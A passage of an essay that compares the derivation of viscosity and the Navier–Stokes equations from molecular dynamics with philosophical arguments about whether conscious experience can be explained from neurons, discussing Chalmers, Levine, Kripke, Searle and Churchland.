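Collisions change velocities but conserve the number of balls, their total momentum and their total energy. If we multiply the Boltzmann equation by v and sum over all velocities, the collision term cancels out, leaving a law that the momentum in any region changes only by flowing across its boundary. The same method gives laws for mass and energy. These laws aren't yet the equations of a fluid, because the flow of momentum still depends on the details of f.

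Frequent collisions remove those details by quickly bringing the velocities at each place to a bell-shaped distribution that depends only on the local density, average velocity and temperature. With this distribution, the laws for mass, momentum and energy become the Euler equations for a compressible gas. Where the average velocity changes from place to place, f differs slightly from the bell shape, by an amount proportional to the mean free path. This difference lets momentum pass between layers of the gas, which makes it viscous. Viscosity vanishes in the limit that gives the Euler equations, but for flows much slower than sound, followed over a correspondingly long time, its effect adds up and gives the Navier–Stokes equations above.

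Other mathematicians had already worked out much of this second stage. They could not connect it to Newton's laws because it requires the number of collisions per ball in each unit of time to go to infinity, while Lanford's theorem holds only for a time too short for the average ball to collide once.

The completed derivation holds in a limit and doesn't give a useful estimate for a real flask of gas. Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, note that the time covered may grow like the logarithm of the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the ball diameter. If we ignore constants and measure ε against the mean free path, the balls would need a diameter of about 10⁻⁹⁵⁶⁶ mean free paths to cover ten collisions each. An argon atom at atmospheric pressure has a diameter of about 1/200 of a mean free path, yet real gases follow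 the flow equations far better than the theorem guarantees.

### What remains unproved

Real molecules are not hard balls. Deng and colleagues extend the derivation of the Boltzmann equation to particles that repel each other over a short distance. This is harder because a collision takes time, so a third particle can interact with the first two before they separate, and because a few particles can collide any number of times. A preprint that OpenAI released in October 2026 proves a similar result for forces that can also attract. Both results are limited to dilute gases. In February 2026, Bodineau and colleagues described the problem as fully open for forces with no cut-off distance, which they consider more realistic. The step from the Boltzmann equation to the flow equations also requires smooth flows, so it does not cover shock waves.

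The largest omission is liquids, because nobody has proved that the flow equations follow from Newton's laws for particles at ordinary liquid densities. Mathematicians have proved similar results only for models with artificial randomness added to the particles' motion.

Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, takes this as a reason to reject the claim that Deng, Hani and Ma solved Hilbert's problem. He accepts that their mathematics is rigorous but objects that the balls fill a vanishing share of space, while a true fluid must be dense, so the equations describe only a "rescaled gas". He also argues that repeated collisions in a dense fluid would destroy the independence on which the Boltzmann equation relies.

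Gao is right that the proof does not cover water. But a gas is a fluid too, and it flows like one as long as its mean free path is much shorter than its container. Argon atoms at atmospheric pressure fill about one part in 2,000 of the space, yet in a pipe a centimetre wide the mean free path is less than a hundred-thousandth of the width. Gao's second objection applies if the collision rate rises while the balls keep their size, because they would then crowd together. In the proof, the balls shrink so much faster than the collision rate rises that the gas stays dilute, and Gao grants that the derivation works in that case. The comment therefore does not undermine the theorem, but it does affect whether Hilbert's problem should be called solved. It seems fair to call it solved for dilute gases.

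The flow equations can fail even where the laws of particle motion still hold. In September 2026, an AI system at OpenAI proved that smooth solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a computer-checked version of the proof. In such a breakdown, the calculated speed grows without limit. Real molecules have finite energy, and the equations above apply only to flows much slower than sound, so they would stop describing a real fluid before that point.

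### Why air and water obey the same equations

Water molecules attract each other strongly and are always in contact, whereas air molecules spend most of their time apart. Yet both fluids obey the Navier–Stokes equations. Air even forms the same pattern of eddies as water when it flows past the same obstacle about fifteen times as fast.

Most facts about a fluid's molecules stay true only briefly compared with the time a flow takes to change. If the molecules in a small region have an unusual spread of velocities, collisions or jostling will erase it almost at once. But they can't erase extra momentum, mass or energy, which can only move somewhere else. After a short time, only these conserved quantities are left to describe, and the equations of flow are the rules for how they move. The kind of molecule affects only a few numbers in the equations, such as the viscosity and how strongly the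 fluid resists being squeezed.

This reasoning applies to liquids as well as gases, and is one reason physicists are confident about liquids without a proof. It also implies that particles quite unlike molecules should flow in the same way, and very simple computer models called lattice gases confirm this. In the model that Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Yves Pomeau introduced in 1986, particles move on a triangular grid, each taking one step per tick in one of six directions. When two particles meet head-on, they leave in opposite directions along one of the other two lines, chosen at random. The rules conserve the number of particles and their total momentum, but otherwise don't resemble physics.

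The particles hop between points on a grid, but their average motion over large patches of the grid looks like the flow of a fluid. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram shows that as the flow gets faster, such particles form pairs of eddies, then regular rows of eddies, and finally irregular eddies like those in a turbulent fluid. He argues that the same fluid behaviour is "almost inevitable" whenever particle number and momentum are conserved and the small-scale motion is random enough.

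That is slightly too strong, since the grid matters too. An earlier model on a square grid, with four directions of motion, conserved the same quantities, but its large-scale flow depended on the direction relative to the grid lines. Six directions are enough to remove this dependence. The erasing also has to be fast. Melted plastics don't obey the ordinary Navier–Stokes equations because their long, tangled chains take a while to relax after being stretched.

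Within those limits, flow depends on how particles interact and hardly at all on what they are made of. Philosophers call this substrate independence. The flow can still be explained from the particles, because the conservation laws explain both why a given fluid flows as it does and why so many others flow the same way.

### Fluids made of a few atoms

All of these derivations involve huge numbers of particles, which leaves open how many a fluid needs. In *Emergent interaction-driven elliptic flow of few fermionic atoms*, Heyen, Gałka and colleagues (2023) looked for fluid behaviour in a cloud of ten lithium atoms.

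In one experiment, physicists held ten strongly interacting atoms in an elongated trap and then released them. In a fluid, pressure falls from the centre of the cloud to its edge, and it falls more steeply along the short axis. The cloud therefore expands faster in that direction and becomes elongated along it. Atoms that did not interact and started with no preferred direction of motion would spread into a round cloud. The ten atoms reversed the shape of their cloud as a fluid would, an effect called elliptic flow. *Few is different* (2025), a later account of the experiment, reports that the underlying difference in momentum between the two directions starts to build up with only six atoms.

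By the usual criteria, ten atoms should not be a fluid. A fluid should be much larger than the spacing between its particles and their mean free path, but in this cloud all three lengths were about the same. There were already hints from proton collisions that so few particles could behave like a fluid. Some of these collisions produce a similar pattern with as few as 20 new particles per unit of rapidity, a measure of speed along the beam, according to *How many particles do make a fluid?* (2021).

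Elliptic flow is a well-respected sign of a fluid, but it is only one sign. Nobody could observe an eddy in ten atoms, and getting a smooth picture of the cloud takes many repetitions of the experiment. Whether ten atoms are a fluid probably depends on which fluid behaviour one cares about. There is no sign of a particular number of atoms at which fluid behaviour begins, and the explanation from particles doesn't require one.

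### Irreversibility and the starting assumption

The Boltzmann equation is derived from Newton's laws, but it has a direction in time that they lack. A film of colliding balls obeys Newton's laws equally well when played backwards. Under the Boltzmann equation, entropy, a measure of disorder, never falls, so gas released in one corner of a box spreads out and does not gather there again. Josef Loschmidt raised this mismatch as an objection in 1876, and it can seem as if the large-scale description contains something that was not in the particles.

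Dekkers and Landsman (2025), in *Irreversibility and randomness*, trace the irreversibility to four ingredients that produce it only in combination: describing the gas by the distribution function f instead of a full list of positions and velocities, starting with independent particles, taking the kinetic limit, and letting the particles follow Newton's laws.

Suppose that after the gas has spread for a while, we exactly reverse every velocity. The balls then retrace their paths into the corner. The Boltzmann equation gives the wrong answer here because the balls about to collide are the ones that had just collided before the reversal, so they are far from independent. If we reverse the velocities at the start, when the balls are independent, the equation works and the gas spreads out. The equation therefore holds both forward and backward in time from an independent start, and by itself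 it provides no arrow of time.

Deriving the flow equations therefore requires both Newton's laws and the assumption about the particles' initial state. Even then, a few extremely unusual arrangements of particles will violate the equations. Dekkers and Landsman regard justifying this assumption as a major open problem.

This still does not make flow strongly emergent. The missing premise is about the particles' positions and velocities, which are facts about the parts. Someone who knew every position and velocity could track the particles without that premise, even in the rare cases where the gas gathers in a corner. The derivation of flow needs no extra law of the kind Chalmers thinks experience needs.

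### Flows that nobody can predict

Even someone who knew everything about the particles might have no quick way to predict a flow. Turbulent flows magnify tiny differences, and often the only known way to find out where an eddy will be is to simulate everything that happens before then. This resembles the computational irreducibility attributed to Langton's ant, though irreducibility is hard to establish in any given case. Zwirn pointed out in 2023 that nobody had yet proved even the ant to be irreducible by his strict definition.

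Some questions about flow have no general method of solution. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow that obeys the Euler equations and can simulate any computer. The flow fills a specially curved three-dimensional space, so it would not occur in an ordinary fluid. A speck drifting in it starts at a point that encodes a program and its input, and it reaches a certain region if and only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop, so none can tell whether the speck will reach that region.

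But as in the Game of Life, the undecidable question is about an endless future, and one can calculate the speck's path as far ahead as one likes. Adding a law of nature that connects particles to flows would not make the question decidable, because the flow is already known exactly and the difficulty is mathematical.

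## The argument that experience cannot be deduced as viscosity can

Viscosity follows from the motion of molecules because it is itself a fact about motion. Many philosophers think that no derivation of this kind could ever end in experience. Their argument has three premises:

1. A reductive explanation deduces what it explains from facts about the parts.
2. From physical facts about the parts, one can deduce only further facts about structure and behaviour.
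3. There is more to experience than structure and behaviour.

If all three are true, no number of facts about neurons will ever give a reductive explanation of experience. Chalmers (2003) defends a compact version of this argument in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*. "Structure" covers how things are arranged in space and how their possible states are related, and "behaviour" covers how they change and what they cause. Viscosity, chemical bonds and digestion all fall under these headings.

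Some philosophers reject the third premise because they think consciousness consists in what a brain does. Those who find that hard to believe but still want to resist the argument have to dispute its claim about deduction or its claim about physics.

### The smell of ammonia

In *The mind and its place in nature* (1925), C. D. Broad imagined an archangel who can see atoms and do any calculation. If chemistry follows entirely from physics, an archangel who has never come across ammonia can work out that it forms from one nitrogen atom to three hydrogen atoms and dissolves easily in water. He can also work out what it does to the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But according to Broad, he can't know that it will smell the way it does, or smell of anything, unless he sniffs it or somebody tells him.

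Broad thought it quite possible that the only way to learn the properties of silver chloride was to study silver chloride. Quantum mechanics has since explained many such properties. But in the ammonia example Broad already grants that all of chemistry follows from physics, so further successes in chemistry don't count against it. Broad also admitted that nobody can prove a law about physical behaviour to be underivable, because we may not know enough about the fine structure or be good enough at mathematics, but the archangel in the example has neither limitation.

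Broad argued that smells and colours differ from motions. We can describe a motion nobody has ever seen by giving its direction and speed, but he thought we could not form the idea of sky-blue without having seen it, however much we thought about colour in general. This is slightly too strong, since David Hume had already suggested that someone who knew all the neighbouring shades of blue could imagine a missing one. But Hume's example doesn't help the archangel, who knows only about atoms and has no other colours to start from.

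A more serious worry is that the archangel may fail to deduce the smell of ammonia only because he cannot smell. Perhaps one has to be in a state to imagine it properly, in which case his ignorance reflects a limit of imagination rather than a fact about ammonia. The same worry applies to the philosopher Frank Jackson's well-known example of Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision inside a black-and-white room and seems to learn something new when she finally sees red. (Chalmers mentions a real-life counterpart, Knut Nordby, a Norwegian biologist who worked on the physiology of vision and had no colour vision himself.) Everyone can agree that Mary gains an experience, but the argument requires that she also learns something she could not have deduced.

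### Heat without the feeling of heat

Explanations of heat also leave out an experience. Physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules, from which they can deduce why a rail gets longer in the sun and why mercury climbs in a thermometer. They can't deduce why a hot bath feels the way it does, but hardly anybody thinks this makes heat mysterious.

Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* that a complete account of heat would have to include the sensations it causes, because we recognise heat partly by them. In practice, scientists show that moving molecules stimulate the skin and observe that the sensation accompanies this, without explaining why it does. Chalmers finds it somewhat paradoxical to explain almost everything about heat except how it affects our experience, but the alternative would be to delay the rest of science until somebody has a theory of consciousness.

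Scientists can set aside the feeling of heat because it is an effect of heat on an observer, and a hot bath would be just as hot with nobody in it. They can treat wetness the same way. Forces between molecules explain why water spreads over skin and clings to it, while how being wet feels is a fact about the person.

The argument about experience depends on this step being impossible to repeat. Suppose a neurologist tries to set aside how a headache feels as a mere effect on the observer. The observer is the person with the headache, and the feeling is what the neurologist was supposed to explain. She may be able to explain everything that remains, including the nerve signals, the wincing and the reaching for aspirin. The complaint that physics hasn't explained the feeling of heat either raises this same problem rather than a separate one, according to Levine (1983) in *Materialism and Qualia*.

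In the early 1970s, Saul Kripke turned this difference into an argument against materialism, the view that everything is physical. He compared the claim that heat is the motion of molecules with the claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres. (C-fibres are a kind of nerve fibre, but in this debate they stand for whatever physical state turns out to go with pain.) If heat is the motion of molecules, Kripke argued, it could not have been anything else, since nothing could have failed to be itself. Yet we seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules. He explained this by saying that we are imagining something else that gives people the sensation of heat. But this explanation doesn't work for pain without C-fibres, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that we have no good reason to dismiss what we imagine about pain, and so no good reason to think that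 pain is the firing of C-fibres.

### Boiling water and the explanatory gap

Levine doesn't think that Kripke's argument refutes materialism, because what we can imagine depends on our ideas, and the world need not match them. But he thinks Kripke noticed something important about explanation. If we learn that pain is the firing of C-fibres, we learn how an injury leads to avoidance, but not why the firing feels the way it does. The firing would fit some other feeling just as well. Similarly, we can easily imagine the brain process behind seeing a ripe apple producing the experience we actually get from seeing a cucumber. Levine named this missing explanation the explanatory gap.

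In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine gives the boiling of water as an example of something that can be explained without a gap. Water molecules move at different speeds, and some fast ones near the surface escape the attraction of their neighbours. The escaping molecules exert a vapour pressure, which rises as the water warms. When it equals the air pressure, large bubbles can form inside the liquid and burst at the surface. At sea level this happens at 100 °C. The same account explains why water on top of Everest, where the air pressure is about a third as high, boils at around 70 °C.

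Levine argues that, with enough detail filled in, we can't conceive of H₂O failing to boil at 100 °C at sea level while the rest of chemistry stays the same. We can still conceive of another substance that boils at 100 °C and resembles water in every obvious way. With pain and the firing of C-fibres, we can conceive of either without the other. The argument depends on our being able to conceive of the firing without pain, because if the firing explained the pain, we should be able to see why the firing can't occur without it.

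Nobody has calculated water's behaviour from first principles in as much detail as Levine asks for, so if an explanatory gap were just a missing calculation, water would have one too. But we know what such a calculation would have to show for water. Boiling, for example, is the formation of vapour bubbles throughout a liquid, and a calculation can show whether molecules behave that way. Levine thinks we lack any comparable account of what a feeling is, because our concept of a feeling includes more than its causes and effects.

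Levine accepts that some facts about the most basic features of the world have no further explanation. As far as anyone knows, the value of the gravitational constant is one of them. But he thinks it would be odd for new brute facts to appear only in highly organised things like brains. Because of the explanatory gap, if we met aliens who behaved as though they were in pain but had hydraulic valves in place of nerves, we would not know whether pain was the firing of C-fibres or something broader that also included the opening of valves, since everything we had observed in ourselves would fit both.

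Chalmers generalises the test using logical supervenience. In his view, one can explain something reductively in physical terms exactly when no coherent description keeps all the physical facts and leaves that thing out. A description of a jar of honey with all the same molecules and laws but no viscosity contradicts itself, so one can explain viscosity this way. Chalmers finds no such contradiction in the description of a zombie, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that talks and behaves the same way but has no experience. He only needs this description to be coherent, and doesn't think zombies exist or could exist under our laws of nature.

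### What people conclude from the gap

People who accept that physics leaves experience unexplained disagree about whether experience is physical. Levine thinks pain may still be a physical state, partly because pain makes people act, which is hard to understand if pain is separate from the physical causes of their movements. Chalmers adds the premise that what cannot be physically explained is not physical, and concludes that materialism is false.

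Jaegwon Kim's account of how the mental could be reduced to the physical is known as functional reduction. We first define a property by what it does, then look for what does it. A gene, for example, is whatever passes on inherited traits. In living cells, stretches of DNA do this, and their structure explains how cells can copy them. Kim thought beliefs and desires could be reduced this way, but in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005), he conceded that the felt qualities of experience could not.

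Kim tried to keep the concession small. Two drivers with swapped experiences of red and green would still stop at the same traffic lights. Telling colours apart is something the brain does, so on Kim's view a physical account leaves out only the quality of each colour. He therefore called the result "near enough" to physicalism. It may be near enough for predicting what drivers do, but someone asking about experience wants to know about the quality of the colour.

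Galen Strawson relies more on the premise about structure and behaviour. We can describe a liquid in the same terms as its molecules, such as shape, mass and charge, but he sees no way for parts with nothing experiential about them to produce experience. He infers that matter must always have had something experiential about it, which is a version of panpsychism. But failing to see how something could happen is weaker evidence against it than finding a contradiction would be.

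Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) give a more recent version of the argument in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference. They say that physicalists cannot solve the problem of experience even in principle. They propose instead that experience is fundamental, and that living bodies which actively maintain themselves are what a subject of experience looks like from outside. Because they start with experience, they do not have to deduce it from matter, but they also do not show how physicalists could.

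Bekkers and Ciaunica also conclude that an AI system can imitate a conscious being but cannot be one. The three premises don't support this conclusion, because they apply equally to living cells and silicon chips. Chalmers also thinks experience can't be deduced from physics, yet he argues in *The Conscious Mind* that running the right computer program would give rise to a conscious mind.

### Do chemists deduce that water is H₂O?

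All these comparisons assume that ordinary explanations are deductions. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny this even for water in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999). To deduce from a list of a lake's particles that it contains water, one would apparently need a definition of "water" that the particles could satisfy, and nobody has an adequate one. The list also wouldn't rule out a second substance in the lake that is not made of particles and does everything water does. Scientists reject such a substance because a theory without it is simpler. If the explanation of water depends on judgements about simplicity, one could accept that pain is a brain state on the same grounds, without deducing it.

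In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), Chalmers and Jackson reply that deduction doesn't require a definition. Most people can tell whether someone in a story knows a thing or has only made a lucky guess, even though philosophers have never agreed on a definition of knowledge. Similarly, someone with complete information about the liquid in lakes, including its structure, behaviour and history, could work out that it was water. To exclude the ghostly substance, they add a statement that the world contains nothing beyond what the description requires.

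They also add facts about experience, such as how water looks and tastes, because these help us identify it. So even on their account, facts about water do not follow from facts about particles alone, and the contrast with experience is less clear-cut than it first appears. But this hardly helps someone who wants to deduce experience from physics, because the added facts are themselves about experience.

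Viscosity is a better example of deduction than water. "Water" is an everyday word with an imprecise meaning, but viscosity has an exact definition, so physicists who know the forces between molecules can derive it mathematically. Block and Stalnaker's objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that viscosity can be deduced. But it leaves open the possibility that "pain" is more like "water" than like "viscosity", and that people could have good grounds for calling pain a brain state without deducing that it is one.

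Kistler has a different objection to deducing the properties of wholes by reasoning alone. He argues that we have to discover by experiment how the properties of parts combine. Broad had made a similar point with two taps that each fill a tank at a known rate when running alone. We can't deduce from those rates that they will add up when both taps are running, and they won't if the taps share a pipe.

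This is right, so the facts from which we deduce a large-scale property must include general laws about how parts act together. The derivations of viscosity use such laws freely. But if we could add any law we liked, we could add one linking certain brain states to pain, and deducing pain would then be trivial. That deduction would not be a reductive explanation, because the added law is not a general one about parts. The rule for combining forces applies to taps, planets and argon atoms alike, and we can learn it without studying a viscous fluid. The added law would cover only pain, and Broad thought we would need separate laws for colours, smells and so on.

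### Identities that need no explanation

Many materialists grant that experience cannot be deduced from physics but say that this doesn't count against materialism. Papineau allows that truths about water arguably follow from the physical truths, because we think of water as whatever does certain things. We don't think of experiences this way, so he would not expect truths about them to follow, even if experiences are entirely physical.

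On this view, pain simply is a brain state, and nobody has to explain why a thing is identical to itself. Papineau writes in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, "Water is H₂O—and that's that." Block and Stalnaker illustrate this with two groups of future historians, one studying Mark Twain and the other Samuel Clemens. When they meet, they are amazed that the two men were always in the same place at the same time. The coincidence disappears once they realise there was only one man. They can ask for evidence that Twain was Clemens, or why he used another name, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens and not somebody else.

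This proposal has advantages. If pain is a brain state, pain can make someone pull a hand off a stove, because the brain state does. The proposal also explains why pain and the brain state always occur together, without a special law to connect them.

Chalmers objects that other identities can be deduced from other facts. Someone with a full record of where everybody was and what they did in the nineteenth century could work out that Twain was Clemens, and someone with all the physical facts could work out that genes are made of DNA. But the materialist admits that nobody could work out in this way that a certain brain state is pain. Scientists usually call a connection a fundamental law when we have to accept it without deriving it from anything more basic, and laws connect different things. Chalmers thinks materialists have called such a law an identity mainly because they were already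 committed to materialism.

His other objection concerns what is possible. Imagine a world where the clear liquid in the oceans is not H₂O but some other compound, XYZ. According to Kripke, this is not a world where water is XYZ, because the word "water" belongs to the stuff in our oceans. But the imagined world itself is perfectly possible, and our only mistake was in how we described it. Chalmers argues that every familiar case works like this. When we coherently imagine something impossible, we are misdescribing something possible. Materialists who find zombies conceivable have to say that here there is no possible world that we were misdescribing, and Chalmers knows of no other example. (He allows one way out, which depends on what physical things are like in themselves.)

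Chalmers (2013), in *Strong necessities and the mind–body problem*, considers a reply from Papineau and the philosopher Philip Goff that our concept of experience may give us no substantial knowledge of what it refers to. If so, we can learn nothing about what is possible from our ability to imagine zombies. Someone who knew nothing about Twain and Clemens might likewise imagine them having dinner together, even though they were the same man. Chalmers answers that anyone who can think about a particular shade of red in terms of how it looks already knows which quality they are thinking about.

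Someone in pain knows how it feels, and it seems that no discovery about the brain will show that it felt some other way. But they might not know everything about what pain is. Chalmers's argument works only if understanding the concept of pain is enough to rule out that pain has a hidden physical nature, and a materialist has no reason to grant this in advance.

### A gap in our concepts

If experiences are physical, materialists still need to explain why they seem so different from anything physical. Many appeal to phenomenal concepts, the concepts we use when we think of an experience in terms of what it is like. They try to show that an explanatory gap would appear even in a wholly physical world, an approach called the phenomenal-concept strategy.

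One version comes from Brian Loar, who suggested that phenomenal concepts are recognitional. We can pick out a feeling as "one of those" without describing it, much as we might recognise a type of cactus without knowing any botany. Physical concepts rest on theory and play a different role in our thinking. We can therefore apply both kinds of concept to the same state and never be able to reason from one to the other. On this view, Mary learns an old fact in a new way when she leaves her room.

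Papineau compares phenomenal concepts to quotation. We can refer to a word by displaying it between quotation marks. Likewise, we can refer to an experience with a thought of the form "the experience: —", where the blank contains the experience or an imagined copy of it. Thinking about pain in this way involves something like a twinge, while thinking about C-fibres does not. The thought about C-fibres can therefore easily seem to leave the pain out. It does, in the sense that it doesn't hurt, but a thought doesn't have to hurt to be about pain. Papineau believes this helps explain why dualism, the view that experience is something over and above the physical, appeals even to people who have never heard an argument for it.

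Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, replies with a dilemma about whichever feature of our concepts is supposed to explain the gap. If we can conceive of a zombie without the feature, physics doesn't explain the feature, and the strategy has introduced a second gap to explain the first. If every zombie must have the feature, it can't explain our situation, because we know what pain is like and a zombie with the same feature does not.

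A materialist can answer that a zombie with such concepts would talk about an explanatory gap as earnestly as we do. If physical facts about concepts are enough to make it do so, our own conviction that there is a gap is poor evidence for anything non-physical. Chalmers replies that explaining why people report experiences does not remove the evidence each of us has from having them. He also warns that this kind of debunking is too easy, since a psychological explanation of why we think red squares are possible would give us no reason to doubt that they are.

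Neither side seems able to force the other to concede. The phenomenal-concept strategy weakens the step from "we can't deduce experience" to "experience is not physical" by describing how experience could be physical even if we can't deduce it. But it does not supply the missing deduction. Chalmers points out that materialists of this kind have given up on explaining experience in the way biologists explain genes, and many of them would agree. They can therefore accept the conclusion of the three-premise argument, but they can no longer say that consciousness follows from neurons as viscosity follows from molecules.

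### Does physics describe only structure?

The premise that physical facts yield only structure and behaviour is easiest to test in a world simple enough to know completely. *The Argument against Physicalism*, a book chapter, uses the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each either on or off. If exactly two of a square's eight neighbours are on, it stays as it is at the next step; if exactly three are on, it is on; otherwise it is off. These rules produce gliders, patterns of five squares that move across the grid. The rules don't mention gliders, but they imply that gliders exist, because being a glider is just having a certain shape and moving in a certain way.

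The grid can contain patterns more complex than gliders, including ones that copy themselves, and a large enough grid could perhaps contain something that deserves to be called life, or even an economy. But the rules specify only that "on" differs from "off" and how cells switch between the two, not what "on" is. The chapter argues that such differences can add up to endlessly complicated patterns of difference but never to a quality such as the taste of salt. Tastes differ from one another in systematic ways that one could map, but nobody could learn from the map what salt tastes like.

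Real physics is like the Game of Life in this respect. Physicists describe mass by how it resists acceleration and how it attracts other mass, and charge by the forces between charged things. Chalmers says that any deduction needs a "conceptual hook", something in the concept of the thing being explained that connects it to the facts about its parts. The concept of life has one because it is about processes such as growth and reproduction, but he finds no such hook in the concept of experience.

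Future physics might be very different. Thomas Nagel remarked that the earliest Greek philosophers could not have understood how matter could be energy, and we may be in the same position with experience and matter. Chalmers replies that relativity and quantum mechanics changed physics enormously, but only by introducing new structures and new rules for how they change. Physicists propose new properties to explain what they observe things doing, so he doubts that they would ever need anything beyond such structures and rules. He infers this from how physics has worked so far, which makes it a reasonable expectation but not a proof about every possible science.

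A more promising objection is that physical things have more to them than physics describes. If physicists tell us only what charge does, then charge may also have what philosophers call an intrinsic nature, which is what it is apart from what it does. Facts about such natures would be facts about the parts of a brain, and experience might follow from them. Experience could then be deduced in principle, but nobody could do it from a physics textbook, because we don't know what these natures are. A zombie would be a creature whose particles behave like ours but have different intrinsic natures. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously and allows it as the way out of his zombie argument. Panpsychists go further and say that the intrinsic natures are themselves forms of experience.

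Even if this is true, the explanation would be unlike any that physicists have given of a fluid. To calculate viscosity, Maxwell needed to know how heavy a molecule is, how fast it moves and how far it travels between collisions, but not what mass is in itself.

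## The case that consciousness can be explained by what it does

Some philosophers think experience consists in what a brain does. If they are right, the argument's third premise is false, and facts about structure and behaviour are enough to explain experience. The best-known version of this view is functionalism, which defines a mental state by its usual causes and effects. Thirst, for instance, is the state that dehydration usually causes and that usually makes people drink. The definition has to mention other mental states too, since a thirsty person won't drink from a glass she believes is poisoned. Thirst defined this way could be reduced as Kim described, and would follow from neurons as viscosity follows from molecules.

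Searle did much to popularise the fluid analogy, but he rejected functionalism. He argued that an unconscious zombie could have internal states with all the same causes and effects as a conscious person's mental states.

### Searle's two claims

In his talk *Our shared condition*, Searle says that consciousness is "about as mysterious as the liquidity of water". Liquidity is a condition that water is in, not an extra juice that the molecules squirt out. Water can freeze or melt depending on how its molecules behave, and a brain can lose or regain consciousness in the same way. He soon adds that consciousness is "real and irreducible". In *Why I am not a property dualist* (2012), Searle repeats that neurons cause our mental states and, as the title indicates, denies that this commits him to non-physical properties.

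Searle compares consciousness to liquidity, but he holds that liquidity is reducible and consciousness is not. He calls the irreducibility of consciousness a trivial result of how we define things. Physicists could define heat as the motion of molecules because they were free to leave out how heat feels. We could also define pain as a pattern of firing neurons, but we would then need another word for the feeling of pain.

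*Searle on consciousness and dualism* (1997) accuses Searle of equivocating here, and the charge seems fair. If only a definition prevents the reduction, facts about neurons should still imply that something hurts, whatever word we use for it. If they don't imply this, the irreducibility is not trivial, and consciousness differs from liquidity in the very respect the analogy was about.

Like Strawson, Thomas Nagel thought that we can see why molecules make a liquid but not why neurons would produce experience. He made this point in his 1993 review of Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* for The New York Review of Books, though he agreed with much of the book, including its attack on functionalism. Searle's answer was that we picture both water and its molecules from the outside, so we can see that one necessitates the other, whereas we have to imagine an experience from the inside. Neurons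 might therefore necessitate experience just as strictly, and only the limits of our imagination would keep us from seeing it. Nagel accepted this diagnosis, but concluded from it that we don't really understand what it means for an experience to be a state of the brain.

Nagel also asks what Searle means by calling consciousness physical. Searle thinks experiences exist only from somebody's point of view, while Nagel thinks "physical" means, in part, not depending on a point of view. Noam Chomsky said that we call anything "physical" as soon as we understand it. In that sense, the word doesn't specify what kind of thing consciousness is, so Searle can apply it without saying anything a dualist would deny.

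Paul Churchland attacked Searle from the opposite side in the London Review of Books in 1994. He is a materialist who expects neuroscientists to reduce the mind to the brain, and he thinks the examples from physics support him. Squeezing a gas quickly raises its temperature, but the temperature consists in the average energy of the moving molecules. Removing energy from water freezes it, but the solidity of the ice consists in the bonds that hold its molecules in place. According to Churchland, the same is true of every scientific example in which small parts cause a large-scale property. If consciousness is like these properties, it consists in something neurons do and is reducible after all.

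The difference between causing and constituting also matters for whether experience can affect anything. A piston's solidity can push a gas because it consists in molecules holding one another in place, and those molecules push the gas. *John Searle's Naturalism as a Hybrid* argues that Searle uses this kind of explanation for consciousness without being entitled to it. If neurons only produce an experience, as a separate and irreducible feature, it's unclear how the experience could move anyone's hand.

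So Searle could keep the analogy and accept that experience consists in neural activity, or he could insist that experience is irreducible and give up the analogy. McGinn, who rejects the analogy, points out that neurons combine into larger structures, but these are only bigger pieces of brain tissue. But a heap of molecules would be just as unhelpful to someone who didn't know what being liquid consists in. Searle's position lacks an account of what experience is that facts about neurons could satisfy, and he rejected the functionalists' attempts to give one.

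### Light and the microwave cookbook

Churchland thinks we have no good reason to call experience irreducible. One common argument is that I know my pain by introspection and don't know my neurons that way, so the two must be different. He compares this to someone who knows that aspirin relieves pain but has never heard that acetylsalicylic acid does. It doesn't follow that they are different substances, and they are in fact the same. Searle replies that he is talking about what exists, not how we know it. Churchland answers that Searle is then assuming what he was supposed to prove, that the felt features of pain are different from any features of the brain.

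Churchland's favourite precedent is light, which consists of electric and magnetic fields that oscillate about a million billion times a second, though it seems nothing like that to anyone who doesn't know physics. He expects the question about experience to be settled in the same way, by whether neuroscientists can match every feature of our mental states to something in the brain.

He also describes the explanation of microwave ovens in *Betty Crocker's Microwave Cooking*. According to the cookbook, microwaves shake the water molecules in food, the shaking creates friction, and the friction creates heat. The last two steps are a mistake, because the shaking already is the heat. Churchland suspects that people who ask how neural activity gives rise to experience are making the same mistake.

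A reader, William Dowling, wrote in to object that Searle was talking about what John feels when he holds his hand over a stove, not the stove's temperature, and that physicists leave this feeling out when they explain temperature. Churchland had tried to deal with this in his review, arguing that the physics of heat doesn't cover the feeling because explaining it also requires a theory of the brain. The physics of heat doesn't cover the effects of heat on Peru's gross national product either, he says, and nobody concludes from this that the Peruvian economy is non-physical.

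This is a good reply to anyone who argues that experience must be non-physical because physicists have left it out so far. But we can outline an explanation of the effect on Peru, in which hot weather ruins crops and farmers then have less to sell. Churchland's critics say they can't imagine even an outline for a feeling. The example of light doesn't help with this, because physicists explained what light is and how it travels without explaining what it is like to see it.

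### Whether vitalists made the same mistake

Vitalists believed that physics and chemistry could not fully explain living things, and many people once agreed. Searle thought the defeat of vitalism should encourage us about explaining consciousness. "We've been in this situation before in the history of science," he said in a 1996 lecture. As biologists learned more about the mechanisms of life, he argued, the problem vanished so completely that we can hardly remember what the worry was.

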